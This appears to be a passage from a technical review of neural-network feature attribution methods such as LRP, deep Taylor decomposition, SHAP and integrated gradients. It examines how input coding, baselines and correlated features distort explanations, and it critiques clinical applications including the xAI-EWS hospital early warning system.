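Because E₊ averages over those inputs while E[y] averages over all inputs, a shift does not cancel exactly. Sixt and colleagues use E₊[y] instead, which makes the formula a true covariance and the invariance exact.

For VGG-16, calculating these quantities from half of the ImageNet training images took three to four hours on four graphics processors. After that, each explanation required only one backward pass. When Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues removed patches of an image in order of relevance, the network's confidence fell much faster with PatternAttribution than with LRP-0 or w². A simpler version that did not separate active from inactive neurons did worse than either.

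PatternAttribution can assign no relevance to an input that the model relies on. In the example, the second input receives none, yet changing it from 2 to 0 would raise the output from 0.5 to 2.5. The attribution also depends on the patients used to calculate the covariances, so two hospitals could explain the same prediction of the same network differently. Input invariance, like conservation, is also a weak test, since a method that gave every feature an equal share would pass it.

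### Whether a shift changes the answer or the question

Kindermans and colleagues treat a changed attribution as an error, but one can object that the shift changes whom the patient is compared with. Gradient × input compares a patient with someone whose inputs are all zero. In the original coding, that person has neither symptom and an output of 0. After the first symptom is recoded as x₁ − 1, inputs of zero represent a person with original ratings of 1 and 0, whose output is 2 + 3 = 5. The patient's output is no higher, so attributing nothing to either symptom is correct.

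Koenen and Wright (2024) argue more generally in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* that much of the disagreement among attribution methods comes from their baselines. In one of their simulations, a feature's average contribution is 2 when measured from zero and 0 when measured from the feature's own mean, and both values are correct.

This is a good answer to the charge of error, but whoever chose the coding also chose the baseline, perhaps without knowing it, and the heatmap doesn't show which one. This can mislead readers of the heatmap. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs, some of which had a translucent watermark that brightened part of the image. When the brightest value was coded as 1, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ gave pixels in the watermarked area about twice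 the average relevance, whether or not the watermark had been a clue to the animal during training.

Clark and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 1 as the darkest value. The networks were about as accurate as before, but the watermark now lowered the relevance of the area under LRP-ε, while still raising it under LRP-αβ. Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mostly follow conspicuous features of the image and not what the network has learned. The implicit baseline of zero probably explains much of the LRP-ε result, since bright pixels now had values close to zero. This experiment is weaker evidence about coding than the digit experiment, because networks trained on differently coded images may not compute the same function.

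The objection is also a weak defense of the w² rule. Multiplying x₂ by 10 moves the root of h₁ from (−0.6, 1.2) to about (−1, 1.99) in the original units. These roots represent different reference patients, but people who switch to a finer rating scale don't mean to ask a different question about the patient.

A better solution is to choose a meaningful baseline and convert it along with the data. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) did this in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, for a network that infers physical activity from heart recordings. They used a recording made at rest as the baseline instead of all zeros, because no state of the heart produces an all-zero recording. Since two recordings can start at different points in the heartbeat, they also shifted the resting recording to match the other as closely as possible. They used integrated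 gradients, a method that accepts any baseline. For LRP-type methods, *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) describes how to restructure a network, without retraining it, so that its explanations incorporate a chosen reference value.

### Koenen and Wright's simulations

If preprocessing changed only the baseline, attributions would still follow each feature's true effect, apart from a constant. Koenen and Wright tested this with artificial data for which they knew the effects. Each outcome was a sum of the effects of 12 independent features, plus noise:

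Y = β₀ + g(X₁)β₁ + … + g(X₁₂)β₁₂ + ε.

The function g was a straight line, a line with bends or a function with jumps. The continuous features had means between −2 and 2 and entered the network unscaled, standardised or divided by their largest absolute value. Koenen and Wright repeated every setting 200 times and explained 1,000 test cases each time. They calculated the correlation between each feature's attributions and its true effects.

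The experiments compared four groups of methods. The first consisted of plain gradients and their variants. The second included gradient × input, LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ, whose reference values are built in. The third contained integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which let the user choose a reference. The fourth approximated Shapley values by averaging over many references.

With standardised inputs, most methods agreed well with the true effects, apart from plain gradients and LRP-αβ. Without standardisation, the methods that used zero as the reference became less accurate and less stable as the effects became more complicated. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT recovered when Koenen and Wright used the feature means as the reference instead. Scaling hardly affected the networks themselves, which explained 91 to 92 percent of the variance in the outcome for linear effects, 74 to 75 percent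 for bent lines and 57 to 60 percent for functions with jumps.

This result limits the objection about baselines. A constant difference does not affect correlation, so a change of reference that only added a constant would not have lowered it. For nonlinear effects, a reference far from the data also makes the attribution reflect less accurately how the effect varies from case to case.

Koenen and Wright did not test DTD by name, but they did test LRP-αβ, which includes z+ as a special case, and it did little better than guessing for nonlinear effects. Standardised inputs are often negative, so DTD would use w² or zB in the first layer rather than z+. The results therefore apply more to using z+ in every layer than to DTD with a suitable first-layer rule. The simulations also left out correlated features and interactions, which are both common in patient data. Still, the differences appeared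 with only 12 features, so preprocessing can matter even with few inputs.

### Categories and bins

A category such as the type of hospital admission has no natural numeric value, so one-hot coding gives each type its own column, which is 1 for patients of that type and 0 for everyone else. Explaining each column separately can give odd explanations. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, describe a model that predicts a low risk of lung cancer both because "smoker = no" is 1 and because "smoker = yes" is 0. They therefore add up the relevances of all columns that represent one category, as Koenen and Wright also did.

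Adding up the attributions of a categorical feature's columns does not remove the effect of the coding. Suppose an emergency admission adds 3 to a risk score and a planned admission adds 1. With one column for each, LRP-0 attributes 3 to the type of admission for an emergency and 1 for a planned admission. Many statisticians drop one column as redundant, which is called dummy coding. If they drop the column for planned admissions, the score becomes a constant 1, plus 2 for an emergency, and the attributions become 2 and 0. The first coding compares patients with someone who has no type of admission, and the second compares them with someone whose admission was planned, which is easier to interpret.

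In Koenen and Wright's simulations, zero-reference methods did worse when each category was coded as a single number, and with dummy coding LRP-αβ did little better than guessing. Koenen and Wright recommend one-hot coding, but their networks also predicted better with it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of coding on the attributions. For categories with 12 levels, the networks explained 48 percent of the variance with one-hot coding and 37 percent with either numbered categories or dummy coding.

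Unlike a shift, binning discards information. Suppose a hospital replaces ratings of 2, 3 and 4 for the second symptom with their midpoint, 3. The patient's hidden neurons become 5 and 0 instead of 4 and 1. The output is still 5, but the z+ shares change from (3, 2) to (2, 3). The attribution should change here because the network has received a different input.

Two studies measured how binning affects SHAP's estimates of Shapley values. Hwang and colleagues kept an income model fixed and sorted ages into 12 bins. For one person, the weight of age fell from 0.99 to 0.37 and its rank from first to fifth. They warn that a lender could hide age discrimination this way. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used 3, 5 or 10 bins and first measured how much the explanations varied between identical runs. For between 45 and 94 percent of people, the relevance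 of age changed a lot although their predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of the features barely changed. Patel also proved that binning has the same effect on Kernel SHAP as explaining the original model with binned data. Neither study tested DTD, but the example with two symptoms shows that DTD can react in the same way.

### Carrying relevance through a known transformation

If a transformation can be undone exactly, a model can be explained in terms of the transformed inputs without retraining. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, developed a way to do this for sound and heart recordings, where single time points mean little to a person. They use a Fourier transform to turn the recording into frequencies, and add a layer in front of the network that turns the frequencies back into time points. This keeps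 the predictions the same and lets them pass relevance back through the added layer to the frequencies.

The two ratings can serve as a very short recording if they describe one symptom on successive days. Their average is m = 1.5 and half their difference is d = (x₁ − x₂)/2 = −0.5. The added layer computes x₁ = m + d and x₂ = m − d. Under z+, x₁ has a relevance of 3, which LRP-0 splits in proportion to 1.5 and −0.5, giving 4.5 to the average and −1.5 to the difference. The relevance of x₂ is 2, which splits into 1.5 and 0.5. In total, the average receives 6 and the difference −1, which still add up to 5. With a full Fourier transform, the relevance of frequency k is

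Rₖ = Σₙ cₖₙ · Rₙ / xₙ,

where cₖₙ is the part of time point xₙ that comes from frequency k.

The division requires a time point with a value of zero to have no relevance. Only LRP-0 and z+ guarantee this, so someone who used w² or zB in the first layer could not simply add the extra step.

Vielhaben and colleagues tested the method on a network that had to detect four frequencies in signals of 2,560 time points. In the time domain, relevance was spread almost evenly over the signal. After the transformation to the frequency domain, the method scored 0.94 for how much of the positive relevance fell on the correct frequencies, compared with 0.51 for sensitivity analysis. With more noise, the scores were 0.80 and 0.46. In another test, they added low-frequency noise to recordings of the spoken word "zero", and the network learned to classify any recording with that noise as "zero". This was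 only faintly visible in the heatmap over time but obvious in the heatmap over frequencies.

Vielhaben and colleagues' example with heart recordings is less convincing. A network that classified heartbeats with 95.3 percent accuracy seemed to use the sharp central spike of the heartbeat, as a cardiologist might. But in 44.3 percent of the recordings, frequency zero, which is the average of the signal, received the most relevance, so they concluded that the network relied on this average instead. The average's relevance, however, depends on which signal level counts as zero. Subtracting the average from a recording and adjusting the network's biases to compensate would leave the prediction unchanged, but the average would then receive no relevance. A more direct test would be to raise or lower whole recordings and check whether the predictions change.

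In *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026) extended the method to wavelets, which show when each frequency occurs. One of their transformations produces more numbers than the signal contains, so there are many ways to undo it. They chose a standard one, but another could distribute the relevance differently. On artificial telephone tones analysed with a Fourier transform over short windows, LRP achieved an average precision of 0.864 in locating the correct frequencies, compared with 0.970 for a method that learns which parts of the signal the network needs to make the same prediction. On recordings of speech and sleep, no method was best on every measure.

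## The hospital early warning system with 33 clinical parameters

Hospitals use early warning scores to notice when a patient is getting worse. Staff measure vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate, give points for abnormal values and add them up. Anyone can see which measurement raised the score, but simple scores miss some patients and raise false alarms for others. *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness* (Lauritsen, Kristensen et al., 2020) presents xAI-EWS, an explainable AI early warning score that uses a neural network instead and applies deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) to explain its predictions. The system used 33 clinical parameters, and people sometimes take this number as a sign that DTD cannot handle more.

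### The patients and the network

The data came from CROSS-TRACKS, a Danish research cohort that links health records through each citizen's personal identification number. Lauritsen and colleagues used all 163,050 inpatient admissions of adults from four municipalities between 2012 and 2017, covering 66,288 people.

Lauritsen and colleagues trained models to predict sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to an infection), acute kidney injury and acute lung injury. They used fixed rules to decide which admissions counted as positive. Sepsis required a suspected infection (a culture sample and antibiotics close together in time) and a rise of at least two points in SOFA, a score for organ failure. Kidney injury required a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The usual blood oxygen measurements for lung injury were not available, so they counted patients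 who had received breathing support without a tube in the windpipe.

The inputs were 27 laboratory values and six vital signs. The system averaged each parameter's measurements within each hour over 24 hours, which gave the network 33 × 24 = 792 input features. Most of these cannot have held a new measurement, because the laboratory values alone took up 27 × 24 = 648 features, while the average patient had only 39 laboratory measurements during the whole hospital stay. Lauritsen and colleagues filled gaps in two of the conventional comparison scores by carrying the last value forward, but they do not describe what the network received for an hour without a measurement.

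The system used a temporal convolutional network, which slides small filters along a timeline. Each of the 64 filters in the first layer combines four consecutive hours of all 33 parameters (132 numbers) into one number. For example, a filter might respond strongly when the pulse and breathing rate are both high. It uses the same weights at every hour and no data from later hours. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, and some of them skip hours to cover a longer period. A neuron in the last of these layers can draw on up to 31 hours, which is more than the 24 available. The network then averages each filter's output over the day, combines the averages into a score for the illness, and converts that score into a probability. Training took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

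### How well it predicted

Lauritsen and colleagues trained and tested models at several times between the onset of the illness and 24 hours before it. They reported the AUROC and the AUPRC. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the illness gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUPRC averages the share of alarms that are correct over all alarm thresholds, and guessing gives roughly the share of patients who have the illness.

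| Illness | Share of admissions | AUROC at onset | AUROC 24 hours before | AUPRC at onset | AUPRC 24 hours before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 2.44% | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.75% | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Acute lung injury | 1.68% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

These results are much better than guessing, but the AUPRC of 0.08 a day before the onset of sepsis means that most alarms would be false.

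The comparison included two conventional scores, SOFA and a Danish version of the modified early warning score, and GB-Vital, a model that builds decision trees from six vital signs. According to Research Outreach's *xAI-EWS* (2020), a feature article produced with the research team, the new system outperformed all three. Some of this advantage may come from the laboratory values, which GB-Vital did not use, rather than from the network.

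The figures also depend on when a model makes its predictions. Several of the same researchers examined this in *The Consequences of the Framing of Machine Learning Risk Prediction Models* (Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues, 2021), using 19,976 admissions to one of the hospitals. When their models predicted sepsis at a fixed time before its onset, the AUPRC was 0.385. When the models made predictions throughout the stay, or whenever staff assessed the patient, the AUPRC was between 0.007 and 0.014. The AUROC fell much less, from 0.82 to between 0.74 and 0.78. Much of the drop in AUPRC must come from the larger number of predictions made when sepsis is not imminent, but a model used on a ward has to make those predictions too. The evaluation of xAI-EWS resembles the fixed-time setting, so the system's precision in daily use would probably be lower than the table suggests.

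The explanations also changed. The 2021 study used decision trees and SHAP instead of DTD, and found that oxygen saturation had opposite effects on the models' predictions depending on when the predictions were made. A doctor who saw only one of these explanations could easily mistake a result of the study design for a medical fact.

### How the system explained a prediction

The explanation module of xAI-EWS starts from the network's raw score for the illness, before the final step turns it into a probability. It uses the z+ rule in the intermediate layers and the w² rule at the input, because the measurements can be any real numbers. The network has no biases that could absorb relevance. Lauritsen and colleagues implemented the module with iNNvestigate, an existing software library.

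The relevances add up to the raw score, not to the percentage that a doctor sees. The final step, softmax, compares at least two scores, presumably one for the illness and one for its absence. With two scores, a risk of 76.2 percent means that the first is about 1.16 higher than the second. Scores of 3 and 1.84 would give the same risk as scores of 1.5 and 0.34, but the relevances would add up to 3 in one case and 1.5 in the other. Anything that affected only the second score would be missing from the explanation.

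Doctors could see the explanations in two views. The first shows a single patient's last 24 hours, with a row of dots for each of the ten parameters with the highest average relevance. A larger dot means more relevance, and its colour shows whether the value is unusually high (red), unusually low (blue) or close to the median (purple). In one example, the model estimated a patient's risk of sepsis at 76.2 percent, and the most relevant parameters were a high breathing rate, a high pulse and a low level of albumin, a protein in the blood. Two other examples show patients with an estimated 90.4 percent risk of kidney injury and 83.8 percent risk of lung injury, respectively.

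The breathing rate and pulse of the patient at risk of sepsis did not seem to rise as the time of the prediction approached, but their dots grew larger. Lauritsen and colleagues concluded that the system gives more weight to recent values. The higher layers must have assigned more relevance to the end of the day, because the first layer's rule cannot have produced this pattern by itself. A filter output passes relevance to its own hour and the three hours before it, so the last hour receives relevance from only one output of each filter, while most earlier hours receive it from four.

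The second view covers all patients who had the illness. Bars show each parameter's average relevance, and a plot beside them shows every measurement, placed by its relevance and coloured by its value. For kidney injury, large relevances occurred with high creatinine and a low estimated kidney filtration rate. This view leaves out the time of each measurement.

In the published charts, the axis for average relevance ends at 0.008. Such small values are normal when a score is divided among so many inputs. For example, a score of 2 spread evenly over 792 features would give each about 0.0025. The small size of the values does not affect the ranking.

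### No evidence against a diagnosis

Both rules give every input a share with the same sign as the score. If the score for sepsis is positive, no measurement can receive negative relevance, and a normal temperature may receive positive relevance as if it had contributed to the alarm.

Lauritsen and colleagues chose the z+ rule partly because they wanted simple explanations in which a feature is either relevant or irrelevant. This keeps the display uncluttered, but doctors who suspect a false alarm need to know which findings count against the alarm. SHAP values can be negative, and in the 2021 study a negative value meant that a measurement lowered the predicted probability of sepsis.

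The explanation is less simple at the inputs than in the hidden layers. The z+ rule gives inactive hidden neurons no relevance, but the w² rule gives some relevance to every input that has a nonzero weight in a relevant filter. Almost every input therefore receives some relevance, even for hours in which nobody took a measurement.

### The same split for every patient

The w² rule divides a neuron's relevance according to its squared weights, whatever the patient's values are. In xAI-EWS, this has an unusually strong effect because the filters use the same weights at every hour. Let pₖⱼ be the fraction of filter j's relevance that goes to parameter k. Leaving aside small effects in the first few hours, where the filters reach back beyond the available data, the total relevance of parameter k over the day is

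Rₖ = Σⱼ pₖⱼRⱼ,

where Rⱼ is the relevance that filter j receives over all hours. Each patient's list of important parameters is thus a mixture of the same 64 fixed lists, one for each filter.

A made-up example with two filters and three parameters shows what this means.

| | Breathing rate | Pulse | Albumin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split used by filter A | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Split used by filter B | 20% | 30% | 50% |
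| Patient with relevances of 3 (A) and 1 (B) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Patient with relevances of 1 (A) and 3 (B) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The pulse gets 30 percent of the relevance for both patients, whether it is 60 or 160 beats a minute. The measurements still matter indirectly, because they determine how active each filter is and how much relevance it receives. This is why large relevances can accompany high creatinine across many patients. But within a filter, the rule cannot distinguish a parameter that activated the filter from one that was normal or one that reduced its activity.

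In the patient view, a dot's colour comes from the measurement and its size from the relevance. The rule that calculated the relevance did not use the measurement when it divided each filter's share, so a reader could easily misread a large red dot for the breathing rate as showing that the high rate raised the risk.

If the lists are mixtures of the same ingredients, they should look similar from patient to patient, and the published examples do. In the charts, the ten parameters listed for the patient at risk of kidney injury are the same ten listed for all patients with kidney injury. The two lists for lung injury also match, and the two for sepsis share nine of ten parameters. This is only weak evidence, because the charts show three selected patients, and people with the same illness tend to have similar symptoms. Comparing the lists for several hundred patients would be more informative.

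The w² rule also depends on the units of the inputs, so rescaling them before training could change the ranking. Lauritsen and colleagues do not mention rescaling when they describe how they prepared the data. The zB rule would have avoided both problems. It requires the lowest and highest possible values of each parameter, which doctors could probably have supplied.

### Why there were 33 parameters

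Specialists in emergency medicine selected the 33 parameters. Lauritsen and colleagues write that the only purpose of the selection was to simplify the model so that its explanations would be easier to discuss. They accepted that a deeper model with more parameters might predict better, but thought it would have made discussions between clinicians and software engineers difficult. Their goal was to demonstrate an explainable system, not to get the best possible performance.

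This reason concerns what doctors and engineers can discuss rather than what DTD can compute. Lauritsen and colleagues did not report building a larger model or applying DTD to one.

The article even notes that DTD's speed matters more as the number of features grows, because methods that pass relevance backward are generally faster than methods that alter the inputs and rerun the network. Its network already had 792 input features, and the article reports no difficulty in computing the relevances.

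The display did not require a small number of parameters either, since it showed only the top ten and could have chosen them from a thousand. Limiting the parameters to 33 made more sense during development, when the engineers repeatedly discussed results with emergency department clinicians to check that the models had learned at least some well-established medical relationships. Such a review is manageable with 33 familiar parameters, but a doctor cannot say whether the 200th dimension of an embedding should matter for sepsis. Lauritsen and colleagues also say that a short list should make it feasible to test the system on a different population.

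Selecting only 33 parameters may not have reduced accuracy much. *Early Sepsis Detection with Deep Learning on EHR Event Sequences* (Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier sepsis model whose inputs were not chosen using medical knowledge. It was trained on the raw sequence of events in the health records of patients from four Danish municipalities. Its AUROC 24 hours before treatment or onset was 0.81, compared with 0.80 for xAI-EWS. The models differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but the similar results don't suggest that 33 parameters were far too few. Other researchers have since applied related methods to models with thousands of clinical features.

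### How physicians judged the explanations

Lauritsen and colleagues evaluated the explanations much less thoroughly than the predictions. They report that emergency medicine physicians inspected the explanations manually, but not how many physicians took part, what questions they answered or how often they disagreed with an explanation.

Such an inspection can catch obvious mistakes, but it mainly shows whether the explanations agree with what doctors already believe. For kidney injury, that agreement was almost guaranteed because the researchers had defined the illness by a rise in creatinine, which was also one of the inputs. Median creatinine was 124 micromoles per litre in patients with kidney injury and 76 in the others. The estimated filtration rate, another highly ranked parameter, is normally calculated from creatinine. Nearly any method applied to a reasonably accurate model would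 have ranked these two parameters near the top.

Inspection by doctors is an even weaker test because clinicians were involved in developing the models. The team kept discussing the models with clinicians until the models showed some familiar relationships, so the final explanations were likely to look familiar. Lauritsen and colleagues also suggest using the relevances to discover unknown relationships. That would require trusting an explanation when it contradicts medical knowledge, and inspection by doctors gives no reason to do so.

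The xAI-EWS paper did not report a test of faithfulness, which would have been simple with so few parameters. Such a test could replace a patient's ten highest-ranked parameters with typical values, do the same with ten others, and compare how far the predicted risk falls. The paper also leaves open whether an explanation depends on the answer being explained. In tests on image networks, the z+ rule often produced nearly the same heatmap for different classes. The three lists of parameters in xAI-EWS differ, but each illness had its own model, so the differences do not settle the question. Comparing the relevances for "sepsis" and "no sepsis" within one model would.

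The article discusses gradient × input, integrated gradients and Shapley values, but does not compare their results with DTD's on the patient data. Lauritsen and colleagues suggest further research comparing how well different explanations inform clinicians. They also say that explanations promote trust, although they did not measure trust or whether the explanations improved decisions. In the Research Outreach article, the team made the stronger claim that doctors "fully understand why the algorithm has calculated a risk". This is hard to accept because the explanation leaves out all the evidence against the diagnosis.

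### Stroke outcomes with seven features

A smaller study, *Opening the black box of artificial intelligence for clinical decision support* (Zihni, Madai and colleagues, 2020), did compare DTD with other kinds of attribution. Its models predicted how well 314 stroke patients would recover within three months, using seven features: age, sex, stroke severity, heart disease, diabetes, high cholesterol and whether the patient had received a clot-dissolving drug. Of the 314 patients, 88 had a poor outcome.

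Zihni and colleagues trained three versions of logistic regression and ranked the features by their coefficients. They also trained a set of decision trees, explained with Shapley values, and a small neural network, explained with DTD. All the models were about equally accurate, with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.83, which helps the comparison because a ranking from a much worse model would be less credible.

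All the methods ranked age and stroke severity among the most important features, which is consistent with earlier medical studies. The rankings of the other features differed. DTD gave diabetes about as much importance as age, which surprised the researchers. The logistic regressions gave diabetes a similar importance, but the Shapley values for the decision trees did not. The logistic regressions also gave sex a high importance, while DTD and the Shapley values did not. Zihni and colleagues could not explain these differences, and noted that there is no gold standard for deciding which ranking is correct.

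They repeated the analysis on 50 random splits of the data, and the DTD ranking varied the least. This stability is useful with so few patients, although a stable ranking can still be wrong.

The study cannot show whether the explanation methods disagree, because each explained a different model. The neural network may have relied on diabetes more than the decision trees did. Applying Shapley values and DTD to the same network would have shown whether the rankings differed because of the models or the methods. The rankings are also averages over many patients, while DTD is meant to explain individual predictions.

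The propagation rule is also a problem. Zihni and colleagues say they used z+ all the way to the input, but they had standardised the features, which makes many values negative. For example, about a quarter of the patients had diabetes, so standardising turns "yes" into roughly 1.7 and "no" into roughly −0.6. The derivation of z+ does not allow negative inputs, and with them the formula can produce negative shares or divide by a number close to zero. Zihni and colleagues compared the absolute values of the importance scores, which would hide a negative sign. It is unclear how much this affected the ranking. Doubts about the choice of model, the coding and the rule thus arise with only seven familiar features.

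*Development and validation of explainable machine learning models*, a later study that also predicted outcomes three months after a stroke, used SHAP instead of DTD.

### Cardiac arrest

*Explainable and efficient deep early warning system for cardiac arrest prediction* (Tang, Cen and Pan, 2022) describes a system that warns of cardiac arrest using the same two components as xAI-EWS, a temporal convolutional network and DTD. The system calculated a relevance for each clinical parameter and ran about 1.7 times as fast as a long short-term memory network, an older type of network for sequences. Its AUROC was 0.850, compared with 0.476 for the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a standard score based on vital signs.

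NEWS had an AUROC below 0.5, which means that it ranked patients slightly worse than guessing would. This is suspicious because hospitals use NEWS to identify patients who are deteriorating. The patients may have been unusual, or there may have been something unusual about how the study calculated the score. The network's result may still be sound, but its large lead over NEWS is poor evidence of an advance. Neither accuracy nor speed shows whether the relevances were faithful to the model.

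### Testing in hospitals after 2020

The Danish team intended to use its system in practice. Aarhus University's *Artificial intelligence can identify hospitalised patients at risk of needing a ventilator*, an announcement from the Covid-19 pandemic, calls the algorithm +Prio and reports that the group was working to test it in clinical settings. In the announcement, Jeppe Lange, a consultant and one of the researchers, says that the explanations make it possible to direct treatment at the cause. This claim goes beyond what an attribution can show. Low albumin may help a model recognise sepsis, but this does not mean that giving albumin would prevent it.

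A notice from the same university, *PhD defence* (2022), announced that Simon Meyer Lauritsen, the lead author, would defend a dissertation on predicting clinical deterioration. The project also examined how to evaluate such models from a clinical perspective, how to introduce them into everyday practice and the evidence for models already in use. There does not appear to be a published trial of +Prio, a test of xAI-EWS on patients outside Denmark or a controlled study of how clinicians use its explanations.

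*Complex models, marginal benefits*, a 2025 preprint, compared the clinical benefit of predictive models with that of NEWS, using 2.16 million admissions to several hospitals. The more complex models offered only a small improvement. If this is true of most hospitals, many may prefer to keep a score that staff can check by adding up the points.

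## Studies with hundreds or thousands of input features

Specialists limited the hospital system to 33 clinical parameters to make its explanations easier to discuss, so the system is not evidence that DTD fails with more parameters. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which DTD explained a network well with few input features but failed with many. The belief that DTD fails with many features may partly come from the older approach of expanding a whole network at a single root point, which does become harder with many inputs.

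Researchers have used DTD and related LRP methods on models with hundreds, thousands and millions of input features. They mostly had trouble with overlapping features and with lists of attributions too long to read, rather than with the calculation.

### Computing cost

Adding input features slows DTD's forward and backward passes by about the same proportion. If 100 neurons in the first layer each receive every feature, going from 33 features to 3,300 increases that layer's connections from 3,300 to 330,000, but the explanation still takes only a few times as long to compute as the prediction.

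Methods that alter the inputs and rerun the network scale worse. Replacing one feature at a time takes 3,300 predictions instead of 33, and it can miss features that act together. For example, if two symptoms are present and either is enough to raise an alarm, removing one changes nothing. Lauritsen and colleagues point out that the number of predictions needed to account properly for such effects grows out of proportion to the number of features. Calculating exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every model. There are 8.6 billion combinations for 33 features and about 2 × 10¹⁰⁵ for 350.

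The largest inputs in this literature are brain scans. Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, applied DTD to MRI scans of 176 × 224 × 256 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), or just over ten million input features. For some of their networks, they recalculated a scan's heat map every time they used the scan in training, or roughly 30,000 heat maps per network. Altering one voxel at a time would take ten million predictions for a single heat map. Altering whole blocks of voxels would take fewer, but would show only how much each block matters.

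### Smaller shares

Conservation fixes the total relevance, so the average share per feature shrinks as the number of features grows. Tinauer and colleagues started from a probability, which is at most 1, so their voxels received less than a ten-millionth on average. As in the hospital system, the smaller shares don't affect the ranking, but they can make a short list of top features misleading. If relevance were spread evenly over 350 features, the top ten would account for less than 3 percent of it.

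Real networks concentrate relevance more than that. *Decoding pan-cancer treatment outcomes using multimodal real-world data and explainable artificial intelligence* (Keyl, Keyl and colleagues, 2025) used LRP to explain how a network predicts the survival of cancer patients from 350 input variables, called markers in the paper. Across all patients, 114 markers, about a third, accounted for 90 percent of the relevance. That is still far more than a doctor would want to read for each patient. A top-ten list would be less misleading if it stated what share of the total relevance it covers.

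With the same number of input features, relevance can be more or less concentrated depending on how the images are prepared and how the network is trained. Tinauer and colleagues trained networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease from scans of the same dimensions under three conditions. The most relevant tenth of the voxels held about 20 percent of the relevance with complete scans, 35 percent with the skull removed, and 75 percent with complete scans and a training method that rewarded relevance inside the brain.

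Some of this difference follows from the method. The z+ rule gives no relevance to voxels with a value of zero, so removing the skull leaves fewer voxels to share it. The special training required at least 90 percent of the relevance to be inside the brain, which typically fills between an eighth and a sixth of the image. Even if the relevance were spread evenly within the brain, a tenth of the image's voxels, all taken from inside the brain, would hold 54 to 72 percent of it.

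### Correlated features

More features also mean more correlated pairs. There are 528 pairs among 33 features and 61,075 among 350, and many clinical measurements rise and fall together.

The two-symptom network shows how overlap affects an attribution. Suppose the hospital records the second symptom twice, and each copy of x₂ has half the original weight. The hidden neurons and the output of 5 stay the same for every patient. The table shows the relevance of the second symptom, summed over its copies.

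| Rule | One copy | Two copies | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| z+ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| zB | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| w² | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.11 |

The z+ rule gives each of the two copies a relevance of 1, so the symptom drops in a ranking of single features, but adding the copies together restores its original relevance. Under the w² rule, the total falls because each copy has half the original weight and therefore a quarter of its square, and the two squares add up to only half the original. Grouping the features afterwards cannot correct this. The hospital system used the w² rule for its inputs, and its 33 parameters included two measurements each of potassium and sodium, so the problem does not require a large number of features.

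Training doesn't have to divide the weight equally. It could give one copy the full weight and the other none, and the predictions would be the same as long as the copies agreed. The copy with the full weight would then receive all the symptom's relevance. Both attributions would describe their own network correctly, but a doctor who compared them might think the two networks disagreed about the disease.

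Keyl and colleagues tried to limit this effect by randomly switching off half of the inputs at each training step. A network trained this way cannot depend on one marker alone when a similar one is available. The technique changes the network, not the explanation method, and it probably spreads relevance over more markers. Other attribution methods also have to divide credit between similar inputs. Shapley values, for instance, must give equal shares to two copies that always have the same effect.

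### Seventeen variables or 10,461 features

In *EffiCare*, Rethmeier, Serbetci and colleagues (2020) argued against having experts choose a few variables as a way to avoid long lists and overlapping features. They used a public collection of intensive care records with a standard benchmark of 33,798 patients and 41,902 stays. The benchmark had 17 hand-picked variables. Rethmeier and colleagues instead used every type of event in the same source tables, from laboratory results to notes about a patient's living situation. This gave 10,461 features, counting each categorical value separately.

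They turned each event into a vector and used a small network to combine the vectors. The network had 70,528 adjustable weights, compared with 1,225,253 in a benchmark model that used the 17 variables. They also trained their own network on only those variables, which helps separate the effect of the features from the effect of the network.

| Task and measure | Benchmark models, 17 variables | EffiCare, 17 variables | EffiCare, all features |
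|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital (AUPRC) | 0.533 | 0.506 | 0.654 |
| Death within 24 hours (AUPRC) | 0.344 | 0.558 | 0.615 |
| Remaining length of stay (kappa) | 0.451 | 0.767 | 0.735 |
| Diagnoses (average AUROC) | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.820 |

The extra features account for all of the improvement in predicting death in hospital and diagnoses. For death within 24 hours, most of the gain came from the new network and data processing. For length of stay, the 17 variables did slightly better by kappa, which measures how well the predicted and actual categories agree beyond chance. Leaving out the 4,296 rarest features lowered the score for death within 24 hours from 0.615 to 0.596 but hardly affected the other tasks.

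Rethmeier and colleagues explained the predictions with integrated gradients, not DTD, so their study does not test DTD directly, but it does show what happens to an explanation at this scale. One patient who later died had 3,438 recorded events in the first 48 hours, and the chart of the explanation highlights only those with an attribution above 0.2 or below -0.2. High lactate and fluid in the abdomen counted towards a prediction of death. One range of readings from a urinary catheter appears among the strongest evidence both for and against death. This may be correct, because the network also received the time of each event, but a doctor could not easily make sense of it.

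Averages over many patients were more informative. The features that most raised the predicted risk of death included a heart that had stopped beating and orders for "comfort measures only" or against resuscitation. Such orders usually mean that doctors already expect the patient to die, so a model that relies on them may score well without giving the staff any new information. The long list of features improved the model's scores, but the explanation gave reason to doubt that improvement.

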